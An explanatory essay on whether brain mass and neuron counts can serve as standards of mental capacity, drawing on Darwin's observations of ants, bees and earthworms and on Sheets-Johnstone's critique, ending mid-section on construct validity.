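# Brain mass and neuron counts as standards of mental capacity, and Darwin's observations on insects

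## What the measures count, and what a standard would have to do

Scientists and philosophers have compared the minds of animals and of people by brain mass, by cranial capacity (the volume inside the skull, a stand-in for brain size) and by neuron count (the number of nerve cells in a brain, or in a named part of it). The reasoning is that the brain does the mental work, so more brain should mean more mind. Charles Darwin gave people a reason to doubt this in 1871, when he cited the ant as a case of great mental activity in very little nervous matter. The philosopher Maxine Sheets-Johnstone later used his remark to argue that no such physical quantity sets a standard of cognition. Whether she is right depends partly on biology and partly on what one means by a standard.

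### Nerve cells, brains and ganglia

A neuron is a cell specialised for passing signals. Most neurons receive signals on branches called dendrites, combine them, and send their own signal along a longer fibre, the axon. A synapse is the junction at which one neuron passes a signal to another. Synapses vastly outnumber neurons, and nobody counts them one by one in a large brain. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a paper on how much storage a map of every human synapse would need, estimates the total by multiplying the average number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halving the result because each synapse belongs to two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. Both averages are uncertain, so the estimate is more uncertain than either.

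Brains also contain glia, cells that support and supply the neurons. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, people have about 86 billion neurons and 84 billion other cells, most of them glia. By contrast, Witthöft (1967), in *Absolute Anzahl und Verteilung der Zellen im Hirn der Honigbiene*, estimated that glia make up little more than 5% of the cells in a honeybee's brain. The distinction between neurons and glia matters when reading published counts of "brain cells", because some include glia and others leave them out.

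A vertebrate brain is one organ inside a skull, continuous with the spinal cord. Its forebrain includes the pallium, which in mammals forms the cortex, the folded outer sheet that handles much of perception, memory and planning. The cortex contains only about 16 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons, or 19%. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head best known for coordinating movement.

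Insect neurons are arranged differently, in ganglia, which are knots of nerve tissue in a chain along the body. Biologists call the fused group of ganglia at the front the brain. Charles Michener's 1974 drawing of the bee, reproduced as *Nervous system of honey bee*, labels a brain, a suboesophageal ganglion (under the gullet) and seven further ganglia behind them. In the brain, most of the cell bodies form an outer layer around a core of fibres, where the neurons connect.

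The mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the insect brain, are the part of it discussed most often in arguments about intelligence. *Density of mushroom body synaptic complexes limits intraspecies brain miniaturization* (Groh, Kelber and colleagues, 2014) describes them as centres associated with learning, memory and combining information from different senses. In the worker bee that Witthöft examined, they held 339,488 of 851,458 cells, about 40%. The optic lobes, which process vision, held another 432,712. A bee therefore has a larger share of its brain cells in its main learning centre than a person has of their neurons in the cortex, but the two structures are wired very differently, so it is unclear how much the comparison shows.

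### How biologists get the numbers

Weighing a human brain requires a post-mortem, although a scanner can measure the volume of a living one. Weighing an insect's brain takes more care because such a small piece of wet tissue dries out on the balance. In *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, a study of a solitary desert bee, Barrett and Godfrey (2026) blotted each piece of brain and weighed it to the nearest hundredth of a milligram, using glycerol to slow evaporation. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives the volume of a honeybee's brain as about one cubic millimetre, which is about a milligram because nerve tissue is only slightly denser than water.

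Investigators can measure cranial capacity from an empty skull, either by filling it and measuring the filling or by computing the volume of the cavity from a scan, so the measure is very useful for fossils. It slightly overstates the size of the brain because membranes, blood vessels and fluid also take up room. It cannot be applied to ants, which have no skull and whose head capsule holds muscle and other tissue alongside the brain.

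Neuron counts for all but the smallest brains are estimates. Researchers count nuclei in thin slices, or in a sample of blended tissue, and scale up. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that published figures for the human brain ran from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, and that the 100 billion textbooks then settled on had no clear study behind it. Estimates for ants came only when Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021), in *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera*, applied the blending method to ants, bees and wasps. Stolte (2021), in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, the University of Arizona's account of that work, gives about 90,000 brain cells for a desert harvester ant, at 400,000 cells per milligram, which implies a brain mass of roughly 0.2 milligrams.

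| Animal | Brain mass | Neuron count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,509 g (mean of four men, standard deviation 299 g); 1,291 g (mean of five women, range 1,014 to 1,403 g) | 86 billion (the same men; 95% interval for the mean 73 to 99 billion); 67 billion (the same women; 61 to 73 billion) | Goriely |
| Honeybee worker | About 1 mg, converted from a rounded volume | About 810,000 (one brain, glia subtracted; counting error ±15%) | Witthöft; *Arthropod spatial cognition* |
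| Desert harvester ant | About 0.2 mg, worked out from cell density | About 90,000 cells, glia included (rough estimate) | Stolte |

The human figures in the table are uncertain because so few brains have been counted. Four men's brains gave a mean of 86.1 billion neurons with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Goriely divides 8.1 by the square root of four, multiplies by 3.18 (the factor statisticians use for a sample this small) and gets a margin of 13 billion either way. The women's brains came from another laboratory and from older people, and their interval barely overlaps the men's. Goriely finds no good explanation for the gap, and knows of no evidence that men and women with brains of equal weight differ systematically in neuron number. Among the five women, the lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. Five brains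 are too few to establish a trend, but these counts are a reason not to infer a person's neuron count from brain weight.

Witthöft's 15% is the error of counting within a single bee and does not measure how much bees differ from one another. Other estimates differ from his. *Maximized complexity in miniaturized brains*, a paper on a tiny parasitic wasp, quotes 960,000 neurons for the honeybee. A 1964 study gave 320,000 to 360,000 cells, which differs from Witthöft's count by far more than 15%, and he rejected that figure as inconsistent with his own sections. The fruit fly has no agreed number either, though it is among the most studied insects. Stolte puts it at about 100,000 neurons, while Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, counted 199,380, give or take 3,400. An error bar like this describes how closely the results of one method agree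 with each other, and two methods can each give consistent results that are far apart.

Ants have no single brain cell count. Godfrey and Gronenberg's short essay *Ant brains* gives a range of roughly 50,000 to 150,000 cells, depending on species and body size. The ant and bee counts also differ in what they include. The *Data accompanying manuscript* (2021) for the Arizona counts shows that the team kept the suboesophageal ganglion and the retinas attached, whereas Witthöft's regional totals for the bee have no entry for that ganglion. The ant figure therefore covers more of the animal than the bee figure does.

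None of this puts the order of the rows in doubt, but it does affect how large the gaps look, as does the choice of measure. A human brain weighs about seven million times as much as a harvester ant's but has somewhat under a million times as many neurons, because cells are more tightly packed in small brains.

### Description, proxy and standard

"A harvester ant has about 90,000 brain cells" is a description, and nothing about the ant's mind follows from it. Godfrey and Gronenberg calculate that an ant brain scaled up to three pounds at the same density would have more than 500 billion cells, and joke that its owner would probably speak more than ten languages. The joke works because anyone can see that a cell count alone doesn't show how many languages an animal could speak.

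One measure of a brain may not predict another. Barrett and Godfrey found that female desert bees had more brain cells than males with brains of the same mass. They also compared two kinds of male, large ones that find mates by scent and small ones that mostly use sight. The small males had larger optic lobes relative to the rest of the brain, as one would expect from their reliance on sight, but those lobes had fewer cells than the large males' did.

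A proxy is a quantity that people use to estimate another because the two tend to vary together. For *Brain composition and olfactory learning in honey bees*, Gronenberg and Couvillon (2010) trained individual bees on smells and then examined their brains. They found that total brain size correlated with how well a bee learned, and that the mushroom body was the only separate part of the brain to show a positive correlation. Brain size is thus a proxy for this kind of learning in this species, but the result does not justify ranking a bee against a mouse or predicting how a bee will do at some other task. Godfrey and colleagues note that recent work on vertebrates suggests that cell number and density may track behaviour better than brain mass or volume does, which would make them more accurate proxies.

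A proxy can also measure something other than what its user intends. Bees have many more brain cells than ants, and Gronenberg, quoted by Stolte, attributes this largely to flight, which requires fast visual processing, rather than to intelligence. Vision plausibly explains part of the difference, since the visual centres make up only about 2% of a typical ant worker's brain. But even without the optic lobes, Witthöft's count for the bee is some 419,000 cells, more than four times the harvester ant's total, so vision leaves most of the gap unexplained. Finding out what the remaining cells do for the bee requires experiments on behaviour rather than cell counts.

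A standard is a rule that settles which systems have a capacity, or how much of it they have. A proxy only correlates with the capacity. Height, for example, is a decent proxy for skill at basketball. Professional players are much taller than the general public, and height helps because the hoop is ten feet up. A coach with a thousand strangers to sort through and no time to watch them play could reasonably start with the tall ones. But if one of them turned out to be unable to dribble, the coach would judge him by his play and not his height. However strong the correlation, height is not a standard for skill, because skill is what someone can do on the court.

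The example suggests a test. A number is a proxy rather than a standard if it makes sense to say that someone performs better than the number would lead us to expect, since that is what error in a proxy means. A fairground ride's minimum height is a standard for who may board, so a child below it cannot turn out to have been tall enough after all. If total neuron count were the standard for mental capacity, a drone bee would by definition have more capacity than a worker. Witthöft's drone had 1,209,681 brain cells, 42% more than the worker. The optic lobes account for the entire surplus. Without them, the worker's brain has more cells than the drone's, and its mushroom bodies also have more. Most people will want to see what drones and workers can learn before they agree to a ranking, which means they are already treating the count as a proxy.

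Animals either have memory or inference or lack them, whatever rule we adopt, so we would have to discover a neural standard rather than choose one. Temperature became a standard in this way. A column of mercury was at first a rough guide to hot and cold, but physicists later tied temperature to the motion of molecules and could then use the theory to correct both thermometers and our sense of touch. A neural standard would need a similar theory, one that explains why a certain amount of the measured quantity, such as neurons, produces the capacity, and that holds for a mushroom body as well as a cortex. It would also have to be right in every case, because a single clear exception would refute it, whereas the same exception would only slightly increase the error of a proxy.

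The claim that a capacity needs some minimum number of neurons is weaker than a standard, though people sometimes mistake it for one. It could well be true of many capacities, but a minimum only rules out systems below it and doesn't establish which systems above it have the capacity.

### Capacity, consciousness and moral weight

All of this concerns mental capacity, meaning what an animal can perceive, learn, remember, infer and decide. An observer can test for it by setting tasks. Consciousness is a separate question of whether the animal has any experience while it does these things. Sentience is narrower than consciousness, and is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. No experiment measures moral weight, which is how much an individual's interests or welfare should count when they compete with someone else's.

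Mental ability does not always go together with experience or moral importance. A pocket calculator does long division faster than any person, but hardly anyone supposes that it feels anything. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point correctly at objects they insist they cannot see, a condition called blindsight, so people too can use a capacity without the experience that normally goes with it. A newborn baby can solve far fewer problems than an adult crow, but few would conclude that the baby matters less.

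Evidence about one of these is therefore evidence about another only with a further premise, which needs its own defence. If a bee learns something difficult, that is evidence that it is conscious only if learning of that kind requires experience or at least makes it more likely. To conclude that the bee's welfare counts, one must also show that it is sentient, since a creature might in principle have only experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Deciding how much its welfare counts against a person's also requires an ethical view, and two people who agree about everything in the bee's brain can disagree about that.

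## What Darwin wrote about the ant's brain

Darwin's remark about the ant comes from a chapter of *The Descent of Man* (1871) on how people evolved from an earlier form of animal. In it he explains how our ancestors could have acquired an upright posture, small jaws and a large skull. The ant takes up only a few lines of his discussion of the brain, and he spends most of that discussion arguing that larger brains accompany greater mental power. Someone who reads only the remark about the ant is likely to think that Darwin believed the opposite.

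### The argument around the ant

Darwin begins by saying that the brain almost certainly grew as our ancestors' mental faculties developed. He presumes nobody doubts that people's higher mental powers are closely connected with their having larger brains, relative to their bodies, than gorillas or orang-utans. He then draws a parallel with insects. Ants, he writes, have extraordinarily large cerebral ganglia (his term for the insect brain), and throughout the Hymenoptera, the order that includes ants, bees and wasps, these ganglia are many times larger than in "less intelligent" orders such as beetles.

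Darwin turns to the other side only after this, writing that no one supposes the intellect of any two animals or any two men can be "accurately gauged by the cubic contents of their skulls". Extraordinary mental activity can go with an extremely small absolute mass of nervous matter. Ants are well known for their varied instincts, mental powers and affections, yet their cerebral ganglia are smaller than a quarter of a small pin's head. On this view, he ranks the ant's brain among the most marvellous "atoms of matter" in the world, perhaps more marvellous than the human brain.

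Darwin's comparison with a pinhead is about right. A pinhead a little over a millimetre across has a volume of about 0.8 cubic millimetres. A quarter of that is 0.2 cubic millimetres, roughly the size that Stolte's figures imply for a harvester ant's brain. Darwin's ant was a different species, so the match is only approximate.

Immediately after discussing the ant, Darwin returned to evidence for a link between brain size and intellect. He cited Joseph Barnard Davis, a collector of skulls, for average internal capacities of 92.3 cubic inches in Europeans, 87.5 in Americans, 87.1 in Asiatics and 81.9 in Australians. Paul Broca, a French anatomist, had found that skulls from nineteenth-century graves in Paris were larger than those from twelfth-century vaults, in the proportion of 1,484 to 1,426. The palaeontologist Édouard Lartet had compared fossil mammals with recent ones of the same groups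 and concluded that the recent ones generally had larger and more folded brains. Darwin added his own finding that domestic rabbits have smaller brains than wild ones, which he attributed to many generations of confinement in which the rabbits had made little use of their minds and senses. He also admitted that some very ancient skulls, including the famous one from the Neanderthal, are large, which was awkward for his argument.

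Darwin thought the skull data supported "some close relation" between the size of the brain and the intellectual faculties. Modern anthropologists reject the ranking of peoples that his contemporaries built on skull averages, and biologists have since abandoned the idea that the effects of disuse are inherited, on which his explanation of the rabbits relies.

Darwin could consistently treat brain size as a proxy for intellect and deny that it was a standard, because a relation between averages can hold even when individuals depart from it widely. His denial was about absolute size and about judging individuals accurately. Davis's lowest average is 11% below his highest, whereas the lightest of the five women's brains in Goriely's figures is 28% below the heaviest. Someone could accept all of Davis's averages and still be unable to tell which of two people was cleverer by measuring their heads.

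The ant also poses less of a problem for relative brain size than it seems, because Darwin thought ants had very large brains for insects. Sheets-Johnstone can fairly use Darwin's sentence against anyone who measures minds by the absolute amount of brain. She needs further arguments, which Darwin did not supply, to use it against every physical measure.

### Dujardin's "organs of intelligence"

In a footnote to the insect comparison, Darwin cites an 1850 paper by the French zoologist Félix Dujardin and an 1870 book on the anatomy of the blowfly as sources. He adds that his son Francis had dissected the cerebral ganglia of *Formica rufa*, the red wood ant, for him.

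Dujardin, who had discovered the mushroom bodies, thought their folds resembled the convolutions of the human brain and took them to be the seat of insect intelligence. Lihoreau, Latty and Chittka (2012), in *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects*, translate the passage in which he arranged insects in a series, from cockchafers (a kind of beetle) through locusts, parasitic wasps and solitary bees to social bees. The mushroom bodies grew larger along the series. They made up a fifth of the brain and 1/940 of the body in social bees, but less than 1/33,000 of the body in cockchafers, so the bees' were at least 35 times as large relative to the body.

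An obvious weakness of the series is that Dujardin had no independent measure of intelligence. He ranked the insects by their way of life and reputation, as Darwin did when he called beetles less intelligent, and then found that the brains fitted the ranking. In *Ueber das Gehirn*, a German summary printed in 1851, Dujardin went further and claimed that mushroom bodies occur only in insects distinguished by their intellectual abilities. Later anatomists found simpler forms of them in earwigs, grasshoppers, small moths and even millipedes.

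Some also doubted that the mushroom bodies had anything to do with intelligence. *The Phylogeny of the Hymenopteran Brain* (v. Alten, 2024), the English translation of a study for which v. Alten collected insects in 1909, describes the dispute. Franz Leydig suspected that the mushroom bodies developed along with better eyesight, but another anatomist replied that a blind African ant had well-developed ones. Physiologists who removed the whole brain found that an insect could live for months and would eat food placed between its mouthparts, but could not approach food a short distance away. F. C. Kenyon, an American who had traced the cells of the bee's brain, pointed out that this proved little, because the operation also destroyed the centres for sight and smell. A proper test would have destroyed only the mushroom bodies, which nobody could yet do. v. Alten cautiously called them the main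 reflex and association centres, and accepted the term "organs of intelligence" only on the assumption that bees can form new associations from memory and experience.

Later evidence that mushroom bodies are involved in learning and memory largely supports Dujardin's guess about their function, but the connection he drew with social life has less support. Farris and Schulmeister (2010), in *Parasitoidism, not sociality, is associated with the evolution of elaborate mushroom bodies*, compared 22 species of Hymenoptera. Lihoreau and colleagues report that, in these results, large and elaborate mushroom bodies were equally common in solitary and social species, and evolved some 90 million years before social life did. They arose when the ancestors of wasps, bees and ants stopped feeding on plants and became parasitoids, insects whose young develop on or in a host and kill it. A parasitoid has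 to find and overpower prey, and many also have to remember where their nests are. Sawflies, which are Hymenoptera that branched off earlier and still eat plants, have small mushroom bodies. Darwin was writing about the whole brain rather than this part of it, but his statement about "all the Hymenoptera" leaves out a large difference within the order.

Even among wasps, social species do not reliably have larger mushroom bodies than solitary ones. Drexel University's *Do Insect Societies Share Brain Power?* describes a comparison of 29 related wasp species, in which the solitary species had significantly larger mushroom bodies. One possible reason is that members of a colony can divide the work. *Sexual dimorphism and morphological integration in the orchid bee brain* discusses a suggestion from a 2019 review by Godfrey and Gronenberg that mushroom bodies grow as social behaviour becomes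 more complex, but only until the colony develops an advanced division of labour and each individual has a narrower range of tasks. Farris and Schulmeister's result is also compatible with some role for social life. According to *Analysis of Synaptic Microcircuits in the Mushroom Bodies of the Honeybee*, they concluded that the expansion was probably a pre-adaptation, which evolved for navigation and later made colonies possible.

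This does not seriously weaken Darwin's analogy, since he never attributed the ant's large ganglia to social life. The demands of foraging seem to matter most, including among beetles. Lihoreau and colleagues cite work on scarab beetles in which the large mushroom bodies belonged to generalists, which must choose among many kinds of food. They also give cases in which a striking ability came with no visible difference in brain size. Wasps that recognise each other's faces have visual centres no larger than those of close relatives that do not, and anatomists have found no special pathway for the honeybee's dance, with which a forager tells the others where food is. Small changes in wiring may have been enough to produce these abilities.

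### Aphids, slave-making ants and honeycomb

Darwin had also experimented on insects himself. He reported several of these experiments in the chapter on instinct in the *Origin of Species*, first published in 1859. He opens the chapter by conceding that many instincts are so wonderful that readers may think them enough to overthrow his theory.

Aphids excrete a sweet fluid, honeydew, which ants drink. Darwin removed the ants from a group of about a dozen aphids on a dock plant and kept ants away for several hours, until he felt sure that the aphids would need to excrete. He watched them through a lens, but none did. He then stroked them with a hair, imitating an ant's antennae as well as he could, and still none did. When he let an ant visit, it played its antennae on one aphid after another, and each lifted its abdomen and released a drop. Very young aphids did the same, so Darwin concluded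 that the behaviour was instinctive rather than learned. The experiment is good evidence that aphids can tell an ant from a hair, but not that they can learn.

Some ants raid other species' nests for pupae and rear them as workers, which naturalists called slaves. Darwin was sceptical of the reports, so he opened 14 nests of one such species, *Formica sanguinea*, and found slaves in all of them. On another occasion he came across a party of these ants that had been driven off by a colony of *Formica fusca*, the species they usually enslaved. He dug up *fusca* pupae from elsewhere and put them down near the fight, and the raiders carried them away. He also laid out pupae of a small, fierce yellow species, which the raiders did not normally take. The raiders distinguished the two at once and ran from the yellow ants' pupae, and even from earth from the yellow ants' nest. About a quarter of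 an hour later, when the yellow ants had crawled away, the raiders came back and took those pupae too.

Honeycomb was harder to explain, since its hexagonal cells look like the work of a geometer. The Darwin Correspondence Project, which publishes his letters, notes that Darwin devised experiments to find out how bees build them. He placed a thick strip of wax between two combs and watched the bees dig small round pits in it, spaced so that they met as they widened. The bees then stopped digging and built a flat wall along the line where two pits met. He also tried a ridge of wax so thin that pits dug from opposite sides would have broken through, but the bees stopped in time and left flat bottoms. If each bee digs a rounded hollow at about the right distance from its neighbours, and stops when the wall becomes thin, the cells become hexagonal without any bee needing a concept of a hexagon.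 Natural selection could have favoured each improvement because, as Darwin argued, well-made cells save labour, space and wax, and bees often struggle to collect enough nectar to make the wax.

According to this explanation, a small brain can produce a perfect comb because the comb requires less thought than it appears to. The comb is therefore weaker evidence of what small brains can do.

### The routes of the humble-bees

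Darwin's longest study of insects, on the flight paths of male humble-bees (bumblebees), was not published in his lifetime. *Charles Darwin on the routes of male humble bees* (Freeman, 1968) contains Darwin's field notes and his 1872 summary. The study began in September 1854, when his son George saw bees visiting a hole at the foot of an ash tree. Darwin expected a nest, but found none when he cleared away the plants. The bees kept arriving every few minutes, buzzed at the spot for a few seconds, and mostly left through the same fork in the tree.

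Darwin traced the bees from one "buzzing place" to the next. Where the route ran along a dry ditch under a thorn hedge, he followed them for about 25 yards by having several of his children crawl in and lie on their stomachs. Elsewhere he posted five or six children, each beside a buzzing place, and had them call out as a bee arrived, so the shout passed down the line until the bee reached him. The buzzing places stayed fixed to within an inch. Over one stretch he timed the bees at a little more than ten miles an hour. On one July day he watched a gap in the hedge for an hour and a half and saw 40 to 50 bees go in and none come out.

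Darwin tried to find out what guided the bees. He dusted a buzzing place with white flour, and the visits continued. He put a net over another, and the bees still came and were caught, though one "prudent bee" flew off and later returned. He inferred from this that they did not find the place by sight. He was most puzzled that males born in different years used many of the same places. He never saw two bees travelling together, so he could not see how one might learn the route from another.

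In 1952, a zoologist named Haas found part of the answer when he showed that the males mark their buzzing places with a secretion from glands in the head, which attracts others. Freeman points out that Darwin had a similar idea, since his notes mention a dog and corner stones, but he left it out of his summary. The scent explains how strangers come to share a route within one summer. It less clearly explains why bees use the same spots again a year later. Explaining that may still require Darwin's own guess that certain hedges and the feet of certain trees attract the species. Neither explanation requires a bee to remember a map, so the precision of the routes is poor evidence of a good memory.

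### Whether instinct counts as mental activity

All these observations are open to the objection, already familiar when Darwin wrote, that insects perform such feats by instinct and not by intelligence. John Kidd, a professor of medicine at Oxford, held this view in his 1833 Bridgewater Treatise, one of a series paid for by a bequest from the Earl of Bridgewater to show the wisdom of God in nature. If an insect builds a perfect nest at its first attempt, without being taught, then it has not worked anything out, and the complexity of the nest is not evidence of the insect's understanding.

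The *Origin of Species* contains a good example for Kidd's side. The Swiss naturalist Pierre Huber had studied a caterpillar that builds a complicated hammock in stages. When he moved a caterpillar that had reached the sixth stage into a hammock finished only to the third, it repeated the fourth, fifth and sixth stages. But when he moved one from a third-stage hammock into a sixth-stage one, it seemed compelled to carry on from the third stage and tried to redo the finished work.

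Rendu, a French writer, drew the opposite conclusion in 1863 from insects that adjusted their work. He argued that bees and ants compare and reflect, though he thought only people have general ideas and self-knowledge. He cited bees that made five-sided cells to give a comb a broader base, changed a comb's direction to fill an accidental gap, or propped up a part that was giving way. He also cited ants that tore down a badly begun structure and rebuilt it. Such cases are stronger evidence of reflection than a perfect hexagon, because the insects were responding to something that had gone wrong. They are not proof, since an instinct can include a rule for repairs, and Rendu had no experiment to exclude that explanation.

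Darwin thought that instinct and intelligence could occur together. In the *Origin* he described an instinctive action as one that we would need experience to perform, but that an animal performs without any, in the same way as others of its kind and without knowing the purpose. He added that none of these marks is universal, and that a little judgement or reason, in Huber's phrase, often comes into play even in animals low in the scale of nature. He placed reflex below instinct. In a manuscript chapter on instinct, he suggested that a young animal's sucking might better be called a reflex action, because a puppy that had lost all the intellectual part of its brain still sucked a finger moistened with milk.

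In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin also disputed the French anatomist Georges Cuvier's claim that the more instinct an animal has, the less intelligence it has. Darwin wrote that the insects with the most wonderful instincts are certainly the most intelligent, and that among mammals the beaver is remarkable for both. His source on insects was an 1870 essay by Georges Pouchet. Darwin's reply would answer Kidd's objection if it were true, but "certainly" is too strong for a claim based on observers' impressions, without any test that separated instinct from intelligence.

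Darwin had doubted the usual ranking of animals since his youth. On page 74 of Notebook B, which he kept in 1837 and 1838, he wrote that it is absurd to talk of one animal being higher than another. People rank the animals with the most developed intellect highest, he wrote, but a bee would doubtless rank animals by their instincts. On page 207 he remarked that people talk of the wonderful appearance of intellectual man, but that the appearance of insects with other senses was more wonderful.

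The sentence about the ant shows the same attitude, because it lists instincts alongside mental powers and affections as things the tiny brain can support. If instincts count as mental activity, the ant is an excellent example and Kidd's objection doesn't apply to it. The objection is stronger if mental capacity means learning and inference. Darwin's experiments show that insects make fine discriminations, but none tested whether an insect improved at a new problem, as modern experiments on bees do.

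### Worms and paper triangles

Darwin tried harder to separate intelligence from instinct in earthworms than in any other animal. Worms plug their burrows by dragging leaves into the entrance, and in *The Formation of Vegetable Mould through the Action of Worms* (1881) he asked whether they choose the easier end to pull. A leaf with a pointed tip slides into a narrow hole most easily tip first. Darwin pulled 227 withered leaves of various kinds out of burrows and found that the worms had drawn in 181 (80%) by or near the tip, 20 by the base and 26 by the middle. So strong a tendency to pull by the tip is very unlikely to be chance.

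This behavior could still be instinct, since worms have been pulling in leaves for a very long time. Darwin therefore looked at rhododendron, a foreign shrub whose leaves are often narrower at the base, and found that worms had drawn in about two-thirds of the leaves by the base. He then tested worms with something their ancestors could not have encountered, 303 long triangles cut from writing paper. The triangles had three-inch sides and a base of either one inch or half an inch, and he rubbed them with fat to protect them from rain and dew. The worms drew in 62% by the apex, 15% by the middle and 23% by the base. On the wider triangles, only two of the seven inches of edge lie within an inch of the apex, so a worm gripping the edge at random would have taken hold there less than a third of the time.

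Darwin thought it unlikely that the worms had pulled at each triangle in several places until one worked, because the triangles that had gone in by the apex mostly had clean, uncreased bases, with no sign of an earlier attempt. He concluded that if worms can form even a rough notion of the shape of an object and of their burrow, they deserve to be called intelligent, since a man in their position would act in nearly the same way.

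Darwin's trial with worms and paper triangles is better evidence of intelligence than anything he had from insects, because he had considered other explanations and designed the trial to exclude them. His conclusion is still less secure than the counts from the trial. A worm might follow a simple rule, such as gripping wherever two edges come close together, which would work for both leaves and paper without any notion of shape. Darwin's results with pine needles show how easily a preference can have another cause. The needles grow in pairs joined at the base, and worms nearly always pulled them in by the base, as if to stop the two points from catching on either side of the hole. When Darwin fastened the points together so that they could no longer catch, the worms still used the base. He decided that something about the base probably attracted them.

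Darwin compared the worms with a digging wasp that the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre had studied. The wasp drags a paralysed grasshopper to its burrow by the antennae. When Fabre cut these off, the wasp pulled the grasshopper by the palps, the small feelers beside the mouth. When he cut those off as well, it gave up, although it could have used any of the grasshopper's six legs. Wasps belong to the order whose large ganglia Darwin had cited ten years earlier as a parallel to the human brain. The two tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but on this evidence Darwin credited the worm with a flexibility that the wasp had not shown.

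## The argument that no neural quantity sets a standard

Sheets-Johnstone's argument starts from a habit of punctuation. Biologists and philosophers often write that a raven "knows" something or that a baboon "recognizes" it, with quotation marks to signal that the animal is not quite doing what a person does. Sheets-Johnstone, in *Consciousness*, an article of 1998 that she extended in 2007, asks what entitles them to the marks. Her answer is that nothing does, and her reasoning is roughly this:

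1. A writer who puts quotation marks around what an animal "knows" needs a criterion that separates real knowing from the lesser kind.
2. Any such criterion is a matter of human judgement and not a matter of fact.
3. Cranial capacities, neuron counts and dendritic branchings (how the receiving branches of neurons divide) are matters of fact, but in themselves they specify no standard.
4. Wherever a writer draws the line, therefore, it is arbitrary.
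5. The quotation marks should therefore go.

The first three statements are premises and the last two are conclusions.

Her main targets are the philosophers Paul Churchland and Daniel Dennett, who both think that the mind is entirely physical. Dennett writes of a lobster that "thinks of" moving a claw, and she accuses him of using a mental word while disowning it with quotation marks. Churchland holds that living things differ from non-living things only by degree, and that intelligence is also a matter of degree. Sheets-Johnstone argues that anyone who believes this should not mark a boundary between knowing and "knowing". Churchland could reply that a difference of degree can be large enough to deserve two words, as with hills and mountains.

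### What the bacterium "knows"

Her main example comes from a biology textbook. A bacterium has receptors for sugars and for harmful chemicals. In the textbook's account, rising levels of sugar produce positive "votes", rising levels of harmful chemicals produce negative ones, and the bacterium "knows" from the balance whether its surroundings are getting better or worse. It responds by briefly reversing the rotation of its flagella, the stiff, helical filaments that drive it through the water. It tumbles for a moment, sets off in a new direction and samples its surroundings again.

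Sheets-Johnstone argues that sampling, foundering and striking out are already cognitive in some sense, because through these movements the bacterium assesses what is good and bad for it. She would therefore delete the quotation marks around "knows". A bacterium has no neurons, so if she is right, even the modest claim that knowing requires some minimum number of neurons is false.

However, the textbook also puts quotation marks around "votes". If it should remove all such marks, then receptors literally vote, which nobody believes. Sheets-Johnstone could answer that "votes" is a metaphor for some chemistry, whereas "knows" describes how the whole organism behaves. The distinction is sensible, but someone has to judge which words are metaphors, and she has argued that such judgements are arbitrary.

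Her demand for a criterion is also too strict. She wants writers to specify the "exact degree(s)" at which quotation marks become appropriate, but people use the word "bald" correctly without knowing how many hairs a bald man may have. A cautious biologist might also use the marks because she is unsure whether the animal knows. Sheets-Johnstone can reply that uncertainty would not explain where the marks usually fall. Writers put them around words for a lobster's thoughts but not around words for their neighbours' thoughts, often without giving a reason. She can fairly ask for a reason, even if no one can give an exact degree.

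### Whether a human judgement has to be arbitrary

People decide what counts as knowing, just as astronomers decide what counts as a planet. But such a decision is arbitrary only if nothing makes one choice better than another, which is seldom true of standards of measurement.

The philosopher Hasok Chang studied how scientists arrived at a standard of temperature when they had no correct answer to check it against. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on his 2004 book of the same name, gives many of the measurements. At first the choice of standard was arbitrary. The notes quote Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard.

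Thermometers set to read 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point still disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26. Nobody could check which was right without already knowing the true temperature. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and calculated what the temperature of the mixture should be. When he calculated 40, on a scale that put boiling water at 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6 and the water one read 19.2. This favoured mercury, but De Luc had assumed that equal amounts of heat always warm water by equal amounts, which John Dalton later disputed.

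Henri Victor Regnault, whose results appeared in 1847, avoided the assumption by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C. Regnault therefore adopted the air thermometer for high temperatures. He judged that agreement was the right test, but the measurements determined which thermometers passed it.

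Philosophers disagree about what this kind of progress amounts to. Isaac (2019) explains in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that Chang calls it epistemic iteration, a process in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before to better serve some goal of inquiry. Thermometers showed, for instance, that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, contrary to how they feel, and people came to trust the instrument over their skin. Chang denies that such progress brings anyone closer to the truth, if truth means correspondence to reality.

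Isaac thinks we can learn something objective from measurement, because methods that depend on different theories sometimes give the same number. Jean Perrin calculated the number of particles in a mole, the chemist's standard amount of a substance, from the jittering of tiny grains suspended in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of an electron with drops of oil, divided the charge of a mole of electrons by it, and got a similar number.

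Sheets-Johnstone could side with Chang here and say that no standard is free of human history and interests. She writes that nobody can identify a standard "completely impervious to human bias", and Chang might well agree. But he also thinks later thermometers were better than earlier ones, so his view doesn't help her show that the choice between them was arbitrary.

### Measuring what nobody can observe directly

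Knowing may be more like intelligence or anxiety than like temperature. Psychologists have tests for intelligence and anxiety but no physical theory of them comparable to the theory of heat. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how anyone could show that such a test works without a fully trustworthy criterion to compare it with. They called the attribute a test is supposed to measure a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures that attribute.

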